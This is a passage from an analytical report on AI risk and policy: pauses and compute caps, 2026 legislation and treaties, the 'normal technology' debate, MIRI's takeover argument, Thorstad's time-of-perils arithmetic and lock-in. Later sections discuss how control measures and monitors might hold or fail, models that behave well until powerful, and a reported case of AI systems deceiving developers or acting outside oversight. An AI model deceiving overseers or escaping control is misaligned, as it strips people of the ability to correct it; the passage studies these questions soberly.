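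Slowing only the best models would also give defenders less warning of new abilities. Open-weight models gain an ability six or seven months after the best models do. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while open-weight developers kept up their pace, that gap would shrink, and defenders would have less time with the ability before everyone had it. Distillation limits the problem, because developers who train on the leading models' outputs slow down when the leading developers do.

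Chips could also pile up during a pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If companies stopped training for two years but chipmakers carried on, the companies would return to about six times as much computing power. If software also kept improving 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates it has been, the combined jump would be about 39-fold. Developers could then make much of the two years' missed progress within months, which would be worse for society than getting it gradually. A pause on training alone is therefore a poor design. Limiting all computing used for AI research, then lifting the limit gradually, would avoid most of the jump.

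Lifland prefers a cap of that kind. In the production function that Cotra used, with equal weights, cutting the computing power for experiments by three quarters would halve the pace of software progress. Amodei thinks companies could get round limits on ingredients such as computing power more easily than limits on what a model can do. He is right that better software gets more out of the same chips. But his checkpoints depend on tests that companies and officials will argue about, and METR's difficulty in measuring long tasks suggests that such tests would leave a lot open to dispute.

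An agreement with China needs something both sides can count. Amodei's model for an international speed limit is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers. Satellites could photograph a missile silo. They can also photograph a very large data centre, but the images don't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Inspectors on site could probably find out, if both governments let them in and trusted them not to steal anything. A total limit on chips would be easier to check than a limit on research, but it would also give up more of the benefits.

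A government that can slow AI development also gains power over AI companies. The Trump administration banned Mythos in June while the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. A president who could withhold approval from any model might use that power to reward companies whose machines obey orders without objection. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for blocking models, which would help. Courts could also review the decisions, though probably not quickly.

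### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

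*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress are considering. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their chances of passing should improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

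Abroad, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China had signed, according to The Next Web (2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

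| Measure | Status | Could it slow anything? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | voluntary, in force | not directly, though auditors may find reasons to hold a model back |
| FRONTIER Act | bill | only if the government blocks a model, since it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | bill | yes, because advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | yes, because the government could limit how fast abilities grow |
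| Paris Call | signed | no, it has no deadlines or common limits on risk |
| Manchester Compact | proposal | not yet, since states have still to negotiate it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | voluntary, one company | slightly |

A rule about releases would give defenders and workers longer to prepare for each model. It would do little about the software loop, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of abilities could apply to that loop, and so could Amodei's waiting period if Congress made it law.

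Burnham wants nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Even if the agreement worked completely and every machine were obedient, people could still misuse the machines. But Burnham also warned about AI that improves itself without human direction. If the agreement required people to understand and approve each step of that improvement, it would slow the transition considerably, because research could go no faster than the people checking it.

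Of the three American proposals, the SAFE AI Act could slow AI development most, but only one Republican supports it. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in the first weeks of 2027, they would not take effect until the second half of 2028. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers before the end of 2027.

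## Is the transition more dangerous than what comes before and after it?

The case for urgency depends on whether the danger is concentrated in a short transition. A law that first applies in the second half of 2028 would come too late for the takeoff Kokotajlo expects, but in plenty of time for a change that takes decades.

"More dangerous" can mean a higher risk per year or a higher total risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year in ordinary times, as in the earlier example, and 10% in total over a five-year transition. The transition is then about ten times as dangerous per year. But ordinary risk also adds up to 10% in about 53 years. If the annual risk never fell below 0.2%, a catastrophe would be more likely to come after the transition than during it, because the period afterward is much longer.

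### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there will be no short, exceptional period. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption comes later, as people and organisations start using the products and change how they work. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the other two stages much, so they expect AI's large effects to take decades.

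Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. Learning can also be slow when mistakes are harmful. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not let them learn through trial and error that caused crashes.

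A chatbot can reach millions of people on the day of its release, but people with access to it don't necessarily use it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after those models were released.

The essay compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, though readers often take it to claim that AI won't matter much. Its authors think even obedient machines can do harm. They worry more about mass surveillance, inequality and concentrated power than about a takeover by machines, because people will use AI to advance their own interests. They therefore accept that controlling machines does not improve the people who operate them. But they dispute the premise that machines will expand operators' capabilities faster than institutions can adjust.

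### How the argument fared in 2026

The forecast of slow economic change looks right so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, and the clearest sign of displacement was weaker hiring of young people in certain occupations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Similarly, METR asked models for new evaluations and got none that its staff found useful.

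Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction in 2025 that is easy to check. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because they thought such events were partly random and good forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in a forecasting contest open to people and machines. The result against a team was closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. This is consistent with the prediction about teams, since the bots did not win, but the professionals' lead had shrunk from 20 points in the spring of 2025 to 0.26. If people are near the limit, the bots should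 stay roughly level with them from here on, so the prediction fails if the bots pull ahead.

Events have cast more doubt on what Narayanan and Kapoor said about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework, "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern.

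In September, Narayanan commented on Anthropic's figures for the automation of its own work, listing several things that people tend to conflate: handing tasks to AI, automating them fully, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Having one does not guarantee the next. In November, though, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, so at least one company seems to have reached the stage of faster progress. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR's redacted report came out in the same month that Anthropic was going public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, which is a reason for caution about this evidence.

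Even if AI starts to improve itself, Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles to its wider effects lie outside the laboratory. A better model cannot by itself speed up a clinical trial or reorganise a ministry. This argument is strong for hospitals but much weaker for attackers. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it changes how it treats patients, but a thief who downloads a model needs none of these. Mythos found software flaws far faster than they were repaired, because thousands of people had to adopt the repairs. Slow adoption can therefore make misuse more dangerous. The essay also leaves out military AI, because the subject is largely secret and needs separate analysis.

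Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as the remedy, which means preparing society to absorb shocks that nobody can predict. They want early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who adopt AI. Most of these measures would be useful however fast machines improve. But institutions would have to adopt them, and may do so as slowly as they adopt other changes. The defences against fraudulent email that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a model evolved over decades.

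Kapoor and colleagues now want to ease some of the bottlenecks, such as by finding faster ways to test drugs. If they succeed, society will get the benefits of AI sooner, and the forecast that this will take decades will become less reliable.

### Could control outlast the transition?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put the worst danger at the end, so on their view a controlled transition only postpones catastrophe. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say their predictions are about "endpoints, not pathways". Dangerous AI might be six months away, or the field might stall for six years and then need six more. Either way, they argue, machines keep improving faster than people can improve themselves, so more and more power passes to machines. Once some group of machines can take the planet's resources,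 the future goes badly unless something in that group cares deeply about people.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that machines are unlikely to stop near human level, where people might still manage them. Within a year, machines playing the board game Go went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give a machine ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of human brains. MIRI also thinks such machines would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and expects that building them with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

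The facts about Go and transistors support the claim that machines will far exceed people, but they are much weaker evidence that people will lose control. That claim needs a further argument, such as Vinge's that a much faster mind would find a way out of confinement. Developers have already seen AI systems deceive them or act outside their oversight.

Each new generation of machines could escape control, even if developers had controlled all the earlier ones. Suppose developers build four generations a year, and each has a 2% chance of escaping control permanently. The chance that control lasts ten years is 45% (0.98^40), and the chance that it lasts 25 years is 13%. But if each generation were half as risky as the one before, the chance of keeping control forever would be about 96%. The long-term risk therefore depends most on whether control gets easier or harder as machines improve.

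Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep the transition manageable by limiting machines' power, however clever the machines become. People can give each system only the access it needs, install automatic cut-offs, make its actions reversible, and have simpler, more reliable systems watch the capable ones. In their guide, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also argue that companies try machines on minor jobs before important ones, so a machine that took its orders too literally would fail early. These trials should catch that kind of machine, but not one that behaves well until it has enough power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a machine's internal workings and using other AI to detect deception.

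Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help as well. Waymo, the most cautious of the four self-driving car companies they compare, became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. They admit that market forces didn't work this way for social media, because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular product. Harm from a machine that slowly took over a company's decisions would probably also be harder to trace than a car crash.

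Despite their disagreements, Narayanan and MIRI both worry about "full" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no people involved. Narayanan thinks people keep control partly because work still has to go through them, and that this control could break down under full self-improvement. He would rather regulate that kind of self-improvement than limit computing power, while MIRI wants a far more aggressive policy.

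Even uncontrolled machines might treat people decently. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well machines would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and about how much weight to give the fact that current models mostly seem nice. The models' apparent niceness is some evidence that current training methods work, but no model has yet been able to do without people, so nobody knows how one would behave if it could.

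Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is very hard to test, since a calm decade would be compatible with it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one wave of alarm about AI safety every year since 2023. Earlier alarms that came to nothing are a reason to doubt the dates people predict, but they are weak evidence against a predicted outcome that has no date.

The claim is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how we get to the end. Decades of fairly ordinary adjustment could be followed by a loss of control. A delay that long would be worth having in itself, since Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive today at 40 years.

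### Thorstad's arithmetic

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the greatest danger might come in the middle. He imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they do and safely pass through "the time of perils", and others perish. Toby Ord takes a similar view of our own position and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. (An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become.)

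The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all later generations. If those generations could continue for millions of years, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction this century seems to have enormous value.

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this does not follow from high risk alone. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries is

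(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, people can expect four more centuries. At 1%, they can expect 99.

Suppose somebody removes this century's risk completely but leaves later centuries as they were. People are then certain to survive this century, after which they face the same prospects as before. Four expected centuries become five, or 99 become 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because the next century is just as dangerous. That is still billions of lives, but far less than the astronomical value that people often claim.

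The gain becomes much larger if the danger later falls. The table shows how many extra centuries people could expect from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. It uses Thorstad's formula, and the column for one century applies it to a shorter period than he tabulates. (His text credits a gain of 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

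| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the dangerous period must be short and the later risk must be very low. The AI transition could easily be short enough, since even Narayanan and Kapoor talk of decades. Making the later risk low enough is much harder, because it would have to fall 200-fold, from 20% to 0.1%, and stay there for hundreds of centuries. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and technology will be even more powerful after the transition.

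Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 20%. They say such estimates have no solid basis, because there is no record of similar events to calculate from. They are right that the figure is a guess, but Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on its being accurate, because he is showing what follows for people who already believe it.

### What could make the danger fall

The dangers of obedient machines would not all change in the same way once the transition was over.

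| Danger | After the transition |
|---|---|
| Haste | falls if the pace of change slows, but superhuman machines might keep inventing things quickly |
| Misuse | falls if new kinds of attack become rare and defenders catch up |
| Seizure of power | falls if several groups have equally good machines, unless somebody has already succeeded |
| War between states | the fear of falling behind fades, but the weapons remain |
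| Loss of people's influence | stays or gets worse, because nobody needs their work |

The last row fits poorly with the idea that danger peaks during the transition, because people still have some bargaining power then and may have very little afterwards.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail and tests it with one kind of wisdom, unity between nations. If the government of a country with 5% of the world's people cared about everyone, not just its own citizens, it would have twenty times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe. India and China each have more than 15%, so their governments would have less than seven times as much reason. Thorstad thinks a twentyfold increase would be welcome, but even that would be far too small.

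Growing wealth might help more if, as Aschenbrenner argued, rich societies spend more on safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but doubts that it works. In the 2020 version he discusses, risk comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one towards it. The 2020 version assumes, too, that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. The later version by Aschenbrenner and Trammell partly answers the last objection because it requires only reasonably sensible policies.

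Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity will not survive in the long run by dealing with one risk after another, and that it needs a "real game-changer". Superhuman machines are an obvious candidate. If they stayed under control, they could find flaws in software before attackers did, design vaccines within hours and help governments verify treaties. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk, but he sets the question aside as too difficult for one paper. His challenge is therefore weakest in the case this report considers.

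### Lock-in

A single authority might keep the risk low for a very long time, but it might also be terrible. A world government with enough obedient machines could use them to stop every terrorist and prevent every war, but also to suppress every opposition party, which would lock in its rule.

Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, when heirs quarrelled, when soldiers changed sides or when another country won a war. Obedient machines would make most of these endings less likely. They could go on carrying out a founder's instructions after the founder's death, they would not change sides, and a government of the whole world would have no foreign enemies. The founder would not have to be cruel to do lasting harm. If the great powers of 1750 had been able to make their laws permanent, many of them would have kept slavery.

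A bad enough lock-in is itself an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, so a single authority would reduce some existential risks by taking on another. Suppose a world of several independent powers would face a 1% risk of extinction every century, so it could expect to last 99 more centuries. Suppose also that a single authority would reduce that risk to 0.01%, which would raise the expected number of centuries to 9,999. How likely must the authority be to turn out well for the gamble to be worth taking?

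| Value of a century under a bad authority | Chance of a good authority needed |
|---|---|
| nothing | about 1% |
| as bad as a good century is good | just over 50% |

The first row is a reason to distrust this way of reasoning, which would let someone who regarded tyranny as merely worthless justify a 98% chance of permanent tyranny. The people best placed to found such an authority would also be estimating their own chances of ruling well, and would probably overestimate them.

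Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related policy dilemma. Defending against a superintelligence that nobody controls calls for central authority over AI, while defending against people who abuse AI usually means preventing the concentration of power, often by making powerful models more widely available. If every machine is controlled, much of the reason for central authority disappears, but some remains because one terrorist with an obedient machine might still do enormous damage.

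Some protections, such as better air filters, secure software and the screening of DNA orders, reduce danger without giving anyone much power over others. A permanent ban on biological weapons would make little else permanent. Where an authority does need wide powers, those powers could expire unless several governments voted to renew them, though the governments might then let them expire just when they are most needed.

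Such measures probably could not reduce the risk 200-fold, but they would be worth having even if they achieved much less. If they lowered the risk in every century from 20% to 2%, people could expect 49 more centuries instead of four.
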